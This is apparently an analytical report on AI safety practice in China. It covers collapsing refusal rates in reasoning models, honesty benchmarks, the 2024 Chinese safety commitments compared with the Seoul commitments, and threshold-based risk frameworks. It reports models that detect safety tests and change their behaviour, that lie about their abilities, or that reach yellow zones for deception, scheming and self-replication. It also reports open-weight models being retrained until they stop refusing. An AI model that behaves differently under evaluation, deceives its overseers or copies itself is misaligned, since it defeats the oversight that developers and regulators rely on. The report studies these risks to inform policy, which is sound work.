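Remler reports that several Chinese developers lost most of their models' safety training when they moved to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. On a benchmark of harmful questions about biology, refusals fell from 98 percent to 6 percent between one release and the next for Tencent's Hunyuan models, and from 96 percent to 7 percent for those of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. MiniMax's models went from 34 percent to less than 1 percent. Refusals later recovered, and by late 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused such questions at high rates.

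DeepSeek's own figures for V3 and R1 show a change in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Reasoning training rewards a model for solving the problem it is given. If the developer does not repeat safety training afterwards, the model may well treat a dangerous question as another problem to solve.

The recovery came only after public benchmarks had exposed the collapse, and Remler infers that the developers added safety measures to improve their published scores. The timing is equally consistent with companies rushing out their first reasoning models and leaving the safety work for the next version. Under either explanation, the developers knew how to train a model to refuse.

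Remler overstates his case when he writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risk, since his own figures show high refusal rates in recent models. His narrower finding, that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks, is better supported. His report aims to show that Chinese AI threatens American security. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organization that also supports AI safety research, funded the report.

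Remler also uses a 2026 independent academic evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but only for the model's score on 40 cybersecurity exercises, where it outscored earlier Chinese models. The score measures how much the model could help an attacker and doesn't show how often it would refuse.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI works on AI safety in China and on cooperation with other countries. Because it applies the same tests to Chinese and Western models, its results are easier to compare than those of companies or governments testing their rivals. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarizes its first report, which covered 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025.

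In Concordia's ranking, only 40 percent of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for their safeguards against misuse, and 20 percent scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT were the only families that always scored above 80. Google's family fell short of this, as did every Chinese one, so the results don't divide neatly between Western and Chinese developers. Concordia has some reason to present Chinese safety work favourably to foreign readers, which makes its unfavourable findings about Chinese models more convincing.

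The models did worse on MASK, a test of honesty. Only four scored above 80, and 30 percent scored below 50. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A model that lies about its abilities or actions is harder to supervise.

Concordia reported in May 2026 that, in the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect from the methods that Chinese developers took up. Annotators or a machine judge can easily tell whether a model refused a dangerous request. Honesty is harder to reward, because a judge that sees only the answer may rate a convincing lie above an honest answer. But Concordia's finding concerns frontier models in general, and Western developers use the same methods,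 so it is not evidence of a specifically Chinese weakness.

Concordia launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. The rise may reflect greater capability rather than another decline in safeguards, since a more capable model can do more damage even if it refuses as often as before.

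Test scores may also overstate how safely models behave in ordinary use. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes models that recognize an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 showed this awareness most strongly, at nearly 80 percent, so the problem affects the high American scores at least as much as the Chinese ones. Clement Neo, whose company Neo Research ran the test, believes that Western laboratories such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese laboratories have concentrated on capability.

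### How many developers publish results

Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers of foundation models published safety test results with any of their releases in the past year, according to Concordia's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, released in July. Concordia also found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Catherine Thorbecke cites both figures in her Bloomberg Opinion column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times.

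Five out of ten is a poor result, given that a company counted if it published results with only one release. But a company that publishes nothing may still have run tests. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that DeepSeek had run tests internally. Outsiders cannot check that claim or learn what DeepSeek found.

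The growth in papers shows that more research is taking place in China, but not that companies apply it. Thorbecke does not say how many of the papers came from developers rather than universities, or how fast other AI research grew over the same ten months.

Outside assessments do not yet fill the gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Companies volunteer their models for testing in June and July, and the institute then issues certificates and publishes results. Remler found the results of such third-party tests in China to be brief and anonymous, so they are of little use to customers comparing products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies' practices rather than their models, again ranks Anthropic,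 OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas, partly because it discloses more. A company that discloses little can therefore get a low grade even if its undisclosed practices are good.

### Why the gap exists

Part of the gap comes from risks that a developer's alignment training did not cover. GLM-5.2 refused malicious questions about hacking but never refused a long exploit-writing task. Zhipu had apparently trained it to recognize bad intentions only when the user stated them. Kimi K2 Thinking's political answers also show how narrow such training can be. The model followed the Party line much more often in Chinese than in English.

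Official priorities help explain which risks developers cover. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that the authorities still focus on whether content follows state rules, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia sees more change. According to Thorbecke, it describes concern shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do, and in September its newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

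Lower effort is the better explanation when a developer has already solved a problem once. Tencent had a model that refused 98 percent of harmful biology questions and then released one that refused 6 percent, so it cannot have lacked the method. The Asia Society's account supports this reading, because it finds that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority.

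Several people the Asia Society's delegation spoke to in China blamed American chip controls, which they said leave laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. They also want the controls relaxed. Their explanation is plausible for large evaluations of AI agents, which can take a lot of computing power. It is less convincing for basic refusals, since alignment training of the InstructGPT kind takes little computing power compared with pre-training.

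A downloaded open-weight model comes without the filter that protects users of the developer's own service. On DeepSeek's questions, the missing filter alone raised R1's unsafe answers from 8.5 to 25.2 percent, and it probably accounts for some of GLM-5.2's disadvantage on biology too. Users can also retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. CAISI left the refusals that Zhipu had trained into GLM-5.2 intact, so retraining did not affect its results, which therefore understate how far a determined user could misuse the model.

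OpenAI's gpt-oss shares this second weakness, because users can retrain it in the same way. The weakness matters more for Chinese developers because they release so many of their best models openly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Better alignment training would protect the businesses and ordinary users who run a model unmodified, but it would do little against someone prepared to retrain it. A developer can limit that risk by withholding the weights, at least temporarily, and Concordia's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

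## The Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

Chinese companies may have borrowed safety commitments as well as training methods from abroad. In December 2024, 17 of them signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, six pledges on how they would test, protect and describe their AI systems. Seven months earlier, 16 companies from several continents had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The two texts are similar in many ways, but the Chinese one omits the Seoul commitment that would constrain a developer most. Companies can also adopt a commitment more easily than a training method, because they can sign it without changing their practices.

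### Drafters and signatories

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state research institute that also tests models, drafted the pledges through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium of companies and institutes. CAICT describes this in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance, according to Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. The signatories call their pledges industry self-regulation, but Singer considers the ministry's implicit backing critical because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities.

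The English version of the list uses registered company names, some of them hard to recognize. DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Beijing Zero One Everything". Under their familiar names, the first signatories were:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine;
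- the language model startups 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu;
- the older AI companies 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime;
- the security company 360, China Mobile, and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

Moonshot is the most important developer that did not sign. Baichuan did not sign either, nor did Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not a company. It is unclear why the two startups did not sign, but their leaders had shown some awareness of the risks. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Baichuan's chief executive compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's chief executive mentioned the possibility of a model with intentions of its own. Concordia AI's review of 2024 records both remarks.

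The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories at Seoul, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese company. The government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions in February 2025, and CAICT counted 20 signatories by September 2025. The additions appear to include MiniMax and 01.AI, which would bring the Chinese total to three. All three also signed the domestic pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed the Seoul text in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

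### The two texts compared

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) consists of six numbered pledges. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has a list of best practices followed by eight numbered paragraphs. The table shows each Chinese pledge beside the closest Seoul commitment.

| Subject | Chinese pledge | Closest Seoul promise |
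|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | Name a responsible leader; set up specialist teams; define "realistic" risk baselines; manage risks from development to deployment; take appropriate measures for open-source releases | Assess risks across the AI lifecycle; assign roles, responsibilities and resources; set thresholds for intolerable risk |
| II. Testing | Red-team models before every release or update; test large models in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Red-team for severe and novel threats, internally and externally; consider results from independent evaluators and governments |
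| III. Data security | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data; restrict access to business secrets and users' data | No direct counterpart |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; run regular penetration tests; prepare an emergency response | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders; reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and a model's capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and risks | Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses; publish a safety framework; share more with governments where appropriate |
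| VI. Research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots; share the findings | Prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society |

The Seoul signatories and the Chinese signatories both promise to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. The Seoul signatories look for severe threats, while the Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model is safe and reliable in ordinary industries. For example, a hospital chatbot that recommends the wrong dose would be an obvious concern under the Chinese pledge, but not necessarily under the Seoul text.

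The largest omission from the Chinese commitments is the system of thresholds at the centre of the Seoul text. Under that system, a company first decides at what level a severe risk would be intolerable, such as the point at which a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. It then measures how close its model comes to that threshold. If the model reaches it, the company has to reduce the danger, perhaps by changing how the model behaves or by securing its weights, and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

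The nearest Chinese equivalent is the "risk baseline" in the first pledge. The official translation calls these baselines realistic, and the Chinese phrase means they should fit practical needs. Each company sets its own baselines, and the pledges specify no consequence for a model that falls short. A signatory could set a baseline for offensive language and none for weapons. It could also find serious problems in red-teaming, follow its own mitigation procedure, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking the pledges.

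Chinese signatories also don't have to publish a safety framework. Seoul signatories had to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025, whereas the Chinese pledges have no deadline. They don't include using outside evaluators or labeling AI-generated images and sound, either.

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to because Chinese law already partly addresses them. Developers have to register public chatbots and image generators with the government and give regulators access to the model before its release. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Companies also have to label generated content. A pledge to involve the home government would add little for companies that already need its approval before launching. But the registration tests mainly cover illegal content, discrimination and commercial violations, so they do not replace thresholds for severe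 risks.

The Chinese drafters added much more on data and infrastructure, and a promise about open-source releases. Singer notes that Chinese products are especially competitive in open source. The Seoul signatories promise to protect unreleased weights but say nothing specific about released ones. The Chinese open-source promise addresses that gap, though it leaves companies to decide which measures are appropriate. A company might satisfy it by recommending a filter, as DeepSeek did for R1, or by taking the much stronger step of delaying the release of the weights.

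Singer suggests that the drafters may have left out the thresholds because red lines could look too restrictive at a time when the government wanted to show its enthusiasm for AI, after its crackdown during the COVID-19 pandemic had frightened the technology industry. This is plausible, but it is his inference, not the drafters' explanation. They may also simply have written about subjects their ministry knew well, such as network security and data protection.

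### Singer's case for direct borrowing

Singer notes that the two texts share promises on red-teaming, transparency, organization and research, sometimes in identical language, and concludes that there are "good reasons to believe" the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text. He also sees a familiar pattern in which China launches a domestic project in its own political vocabulary shortly before joining an international one. In 2023 it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, held in Britain. He argues that a domestic origin gives an idea lasting legitimacy in China.

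The people involved certainly had the opportunity to learn from the Seoul summit. Its organizers approached Chinese companies beforehand, and the British announcement included endorsements from Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Center for Long-term AI and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. A month later, Zhipu's chief executive spoke about his company's participation at the same Beijing conference where his counterparts at Moonshot and Baichuan discussed the dangers of AI. CAICT follows foreign AI policy closely and very probably knew the Seoul text by December.

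The wording is weaker evidence than Singer suggests, because the closest matches predate the Seoul commitments. Chinese signatories promise information about a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Seoul signatories promise to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". American companies had already made that promise in almost the same words at the White House in July 2023, and the G7 countries repeated it in their Hiroshima Code of Conduct that October. The British government acknowledged that the Seoul commitments build on both.

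In one small detail, the last Chinese pledge is closer to the White House text than to the Seoul text. It promises help with "the most pressing challenges faced by society", and the White House text also refers to society's greatest challenges, while the Seoul text refers to the world's. This is weak evidence, especially in translation, but it shows how difficult it is to tell a copy of the Seoul text from a copy of its predecessors.

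The Seoul commitments' main advance on earlier ones was their thresholds and the published frameworks built around them, and the Chinese text has neither. If its drafters worked from the Seoul text, they kept mostly what that text had taken from the earlier commitments. The Chinese text's risk baselines are the best textual evidence for Singer's view, since they look like thresholds without the obligation to stop.

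Other parts have domestic precedents. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials had produced an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020, so the alliance did not need a foreign model for the format. In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, the alliance and CAICT launched a safety benchmark for content, data security and ethics, which covered much of what the second and third pledges later addressed. Frontier risks were also on the domestic agenda by December. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September, discusses misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

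On the scale of evidence used for training methods, this counts as resemblance, because the Chinese drafters credit no source, whereas Alibaba cited Stanford for DPO. In its 2026 report, CAICT describes the Seoul commitments directly after its own, as another example of industry self-regulation, and claims no link between them. It summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, again leaving out the thresholds.

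The Seoul commitments probably gave the Chinese drafters a reason to write their pledges when they did. The evidence that they worked from the Seoul text is weaker, and settling the question would require drafts or testimony from CAICT. Broader Western influence is much more likely, because the White House and Hiroshima texts belong to the same family of documents. If Singer is right, publication also reached more Chinese companies than direct persuasion did. The organizers persuaded one Chinese company to sign at the summit, and the domestic version then brought in 16 others, but on easier terms.

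### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In July 2025, a revised version of the pledges appeared under a different organization, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which had launched that February on the sidelines of the Paris summit. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes founded by Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins through interviews and Chinese documents.

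The association is a coalition of existing bodies, and the last word of its Chinese name means "network". Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and another institute under the same ministry. Its prominent figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan. Singer and colleagues think this structure saved the government from choosing a winner among competing institutions.

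CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. It also had no staff or budget of its own in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), which Singer and colleagues based largely on their paper. The article describes CnAISDA's relationship with the Chinese government as still ambiguous. In July 2025, however, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that CnAISDA's founders had the government's support.

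Singer and colleagues cite the association as an example of ideas about AI safety spreading between political systems without a treaty. This is fair for the idea of a national institute, but the association did not take up testing as a function of its own, and testing is the most useful thing the British and American institutes do for safety. Americans may also find it awkward to work with the association. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars unlicensed exports of technology to listed organizations. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage researchers.

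CAICT led the revision, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five pledges are essentially the same. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations and to prevent it. A new seventh pledge covers public education and training, as well as international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in identifying and reducing risks.

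Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference where CAICT presented the revised pledges, finds that they put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but do not define the risks. At the same session, Yu warned about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which the pledges mention.

The revision also removed research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots from the sixth pledge. That phrase was the only one in the original document that came close to addressing loss of control. The new version concentrates on abuse by humans instead. It still contains no thresholds, although the drafters had had more than a year to study those in the Seoul text.

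### What companies disclosed

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting information on how companies were carrying out the original pledges. By July, 18 companies had contributed to a public website listing 43 practices. CAICT says the practices cover subjects including the organization of safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

This is more than many voluntary agreements produce. However, the disclosures are short and offer little insight into what any particular company does. Concordia AI calls them "relatively generic". An outsider who reads only that companies conduct red-teaming still doesn't know how many people work on a safety team, whether they can delay a release, or what happened the last time a model failed a test.

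Nobody appears to have verified the disclosures either. In January 2026 CAICT still listed tests and cooperation with third parties among the ways the industry could in future ensure that companies' statements were true. CAICT could at least compare a company's claims about testing with how the company's models behave, because its safety benchmark has more than a million test items and uses over 20 attack methods. But it also complains that the industry has no authoritative, unified testing system and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

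Judging by the developers' own technical reports, a signature is a poor guide to whether a company publishes safety results. DeepSeek, which signed, and Moonshot, which did not, both published safety tests in 2025. Zhipu signed both the Chinese and the Seoul commitments but published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek may have been responding to the pledges, but scrutiny from scientific reviewers and bad publicity about R1's security are at least as good explanations.

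### Did DeepSeek skip a second round?

AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments" in July 2025. If true, this is a bad sign, because the company had become China's best-known AI developer six months earlier.

The opposing view is that there was no second round for companies to sign. The July text supports this, since it presents the members of CnAISDA, which are research institutions, as the initiators and lists no company signatories. CAICT announced that it would work with the companies that had signed to put the new framework into practice, which makes the revision look more like a plan for further work.

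The number of companies also suggests that DeepSeek remained a signatory of the original pledges. In July, Concordia AI found five new names on the alliance's website: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Qi An-Xin and Sangfor. They brought the total from the original 17 to 22, the same number CAICT gave in January 2026.

CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies that disclosed their practices, so it does not show whether DeepSeek was among them. At least four of the 22 signatories did not take part. If DeepSeek was one of those four or more, that would be better evidence of reluctance than its absence from a document that companies had no obvious way to sign.

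### Compliance in China and the West

Assessments of compliance with the Seoul commitments show no clear split by country. AI Frontiers describes global compliance as patchy and says none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which compared eight developers in late 2025, gave a more favorable assessment of Zhipu.

| Developers | Status under the Seoul commitments, late 2025 |
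|---|---|
| Five Western developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI) | All had signed and published a framework. Two had substantially implemented it, by their own account; one was still implementing it; for two, the extent was unclear |
| Zhipu | Had signed and published a framework; implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Had not signed |

The two verdicts on Zhipu can both be right only if publishing a framework and starting to implement it do not count as fulfilling the commitments. Most of the Western companies had not fulfilled them by that standard either. The two best results also rely on the companies' own survey answers, so the table partly measures how willing they were to describe themselves favourably.

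Both Chinese and Western companies declined to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for its July 2025 index. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu returned it, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (*FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). Zhipu still received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek. The *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) reasonably cautions that the index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China has regulations that reduce the need for voluntary measures. This caution applies more to content and privacy, which Chinese rules cover in detail, than to the severe risks that the Seoul signatories promised to address.

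The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind substantially ahead of xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The weaker group had major gaps in its disclosure of risk assessments and the completeness of its safety frameworks. Two of the five, xAI and Meta, are American companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had also slipped in places. Its latest risk assessment did not include a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

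The earlier American promises had a similar weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) recommends that companies disclose how they meet their commitments and that outsiders be able to verify those disclosures. The Chinese signatories have made some progress on the first recommendation with their 43 practices, but none on the second.

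Comparing compliance rates would still make the Chinese pledges look better than they should, because most of them are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. A Seoul signatory that did not publish a framework by February 2025 plainly missed a deadline. A Chinese signatory that names a safety leader and does some testing can claim to have kept much of its pledge, even if it has never considered what it would do about a model that helps people make weapons.

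### The pledges in 2026

CAICT's January 2026 guidance went further than the pledges by advising developers to decide in advance how much frontier risk they will accept. It uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example. In CAICT's summary, OpenAI rates its models' risks on four levels and releases only models rated medium or below.

This is a much clearer case of uptake than the pledges, since CAICT names the source and links to it. However, CAICT cites the second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, while describing the categories and release rule of the first, so its readers got an outdated account of the thresholds. OpenAI had since dropped persuasion as a category and changed its levels. CAICT may have worked from older notes or a secondary summary.

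The same guidance, from an institute under a Chinese ministry, recommends Stanford's DPO for teaching a model the difference between safe and unsafe answers, although Alibaba had moved DPO away from harmlessness in Qwen2.5. It recommends GRPO for improving the model's safety further. Neither recommendation binds the companies that signed the pledges.

A law could make the 2024 pledges binding. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission called for faster progress on a national AI law, according to *人工智能月刊*, the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly review of AI regulation (2026). Legislators have been considering such a law since at least 2024, so the call does not mean that one is close. But Singer points out that the alliance's earlier recommendations, including its self-discipline pledge, formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If officials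 use the 2024 pledges in the same way, the vague promise of a "realistic" baseline could become a legal duty, and the regulator would have to decide what a company must do when its model fails to meet the baseline.

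## Chinese frameworks for managing severe AI risks

The 17 companies that first signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments did not promise to set thresholds for severe risks. Seven months later, in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework built around such thresholds. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has updated its national guidance every year. The 2026 version covers behaviour that Western laboratories and testers had only recently reported. But both documents are advisory, and no major Chinese company appears to have published a framework that commits it to act on its own test results.

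### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. METR, an American organization that tests advanced models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first such policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) dates OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework to late 2023.

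The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, tracks three dangerous capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

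OpenAI then tests the model and compares the results with these thresholds. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and protecting its weights from theft. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Alignment training is therefore one of several responses to a dangerous test result, and the framework determines when it has to be good enough.

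The results are rarely clear-cut, because a model that answers difficult questions about viruses may still not help a novice much in a laboratory. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology and applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

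A company that writes its own framework also chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Semafor reported, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Chinese developers who base their frameworks on Anthropic's now have a weaker commitment to follow than the one it published in 2023.

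### The Shanghai framework

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is written for any developer of general-purpose AI. It divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the result, reducing the risk, and governing the whole process. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

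Each area has a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both.

| | OpenAI's framework (2025) | The Shanghai framework |
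|---|---|---|
| Who follows it | OpenAI | Any developer that chooses to |
| What sets the risk level | Mainly what the model can do | What it can do, where it runs and who might misuse it |
| Lower threshold | High: safeguards before release | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Upper threshold | Critical: safeguards during development too | Red line: suspension of development or deployment |
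| Persuasion | No longer a tracked category | Included |

The Shanghai framework's main change is to measure risk by considering a model's capability together with its deployment environment and the possible source of a threat. For example, a developer that offers a model good at finding security flaws only as an online service can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If the developer releases the weights, a criminal can run the same model without supervision, so the release could fall into a higher-risk zone even though the capability is identical.

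This is a sensible adjustment for a country whose developers release so many open-weight models. It also leaves more room for judgment, so a developer that doesn't like a capability result can argue that few criminals have the necessary hardware, or that its customers are trustworthy.

Parts of the framework clearly resemble Western ones, particularly the way it links dangerous capabilities to thresholds and safeguards. Concordia AI had also encountered these ideas early. AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2023* summarizes a talk on security standards that become stricter as risks increase, in terms that match Anthropic's September 2023 policy.

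The red lines have a more mixed origin, as Chinese scientists helped to formulate the idea that a Chinese laboratory could draw on by 2025. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing signed a joint statement proposing red lines for AI. The proposed red lines covered unauthorised self-replication and self-improvement, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about these dangers. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and the Western computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

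The evidence of borrowing is stronger for the evaluations. Chen and colleagues cite work by Anthropic and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. They also cite Inspect, the openly published testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. AI Frontiers confirms that the laboratory used Inspect, which counts as reuse of published code, the second-strongest grade of evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that both the risks studied and the methods had moved closer to those in American and British evaluations.

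### What the evaluations found

Chen and colleagues tested Chinese and foreign models. Their references include Google's Gemini 2.5, Mistral Small 3.1 and models from DeepSeek. None of the tested models crossed a red line, but several areas raised concern.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
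| Self-replication | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone possible for most models |

Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests, according to the acknowledgments in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The results did not settle whether the models had crossed the yellow line, and the researchers wanted more detailed study of how an attacker might use them. OpenAI had reached a similarly uncertain conclusion about ChatGPT agent in the same month, but it owned that model and could add safeguards. Shanghai AI Laboratory could warn the companies whose models it tested, but it had no authority to make them respond. Under the framework's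 rules, most of these models needed stronger safeguards and controlled deployment because of their powers of persuasion, yet they were already public and some had open weights.

The laboratory later developed a harder cyberattack test, PACEbench, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In it, a model has to find vulnerable computers in a network, combine several attacks and get past real defences. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the researchers tested seven leading models. Some succeeded at simple tasks with a single vulnerability, but they did much worse in complex networks, and none got past a defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks, but models' hacking skills have improved so much since then that this conclusion is out of date.

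In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of its evaluation report, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It added 17 difficult scenarios to PACEbench and a system in which one AI attacks software while another repairs it. The update covers cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biological and chemical risks, where the first results had been least conclusive.

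Version 2.0 of the framework followed in July 2026. It has separate red lines for chemical risks, as well as for cyberattacks, biological risks, persuasion and loss of control.

### The national framework

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of risks with recommended responses, which makes it a different kind of framework from OpenAI's. The risks range from biased training data to loss of human control.

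The 2024 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework already included the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, kept the overall structure. It mainly added a more detailed classification of risks and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework's acknowledgments list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Two of China's largest AI developers therefore had some part in the national guidance, although neither has published its own framework.

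The national grading principles differ from Western capability thresholds. In version 3.0, TC260 recommends grading risks by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. A mediocre model that advises millions of patients could therefore receive a higher grade than a much more capable one in a research laboratory. This approach is reasonable for ordinary harms but less suitable for a model that could help design a pathogen, because a single user might cause a disaster.

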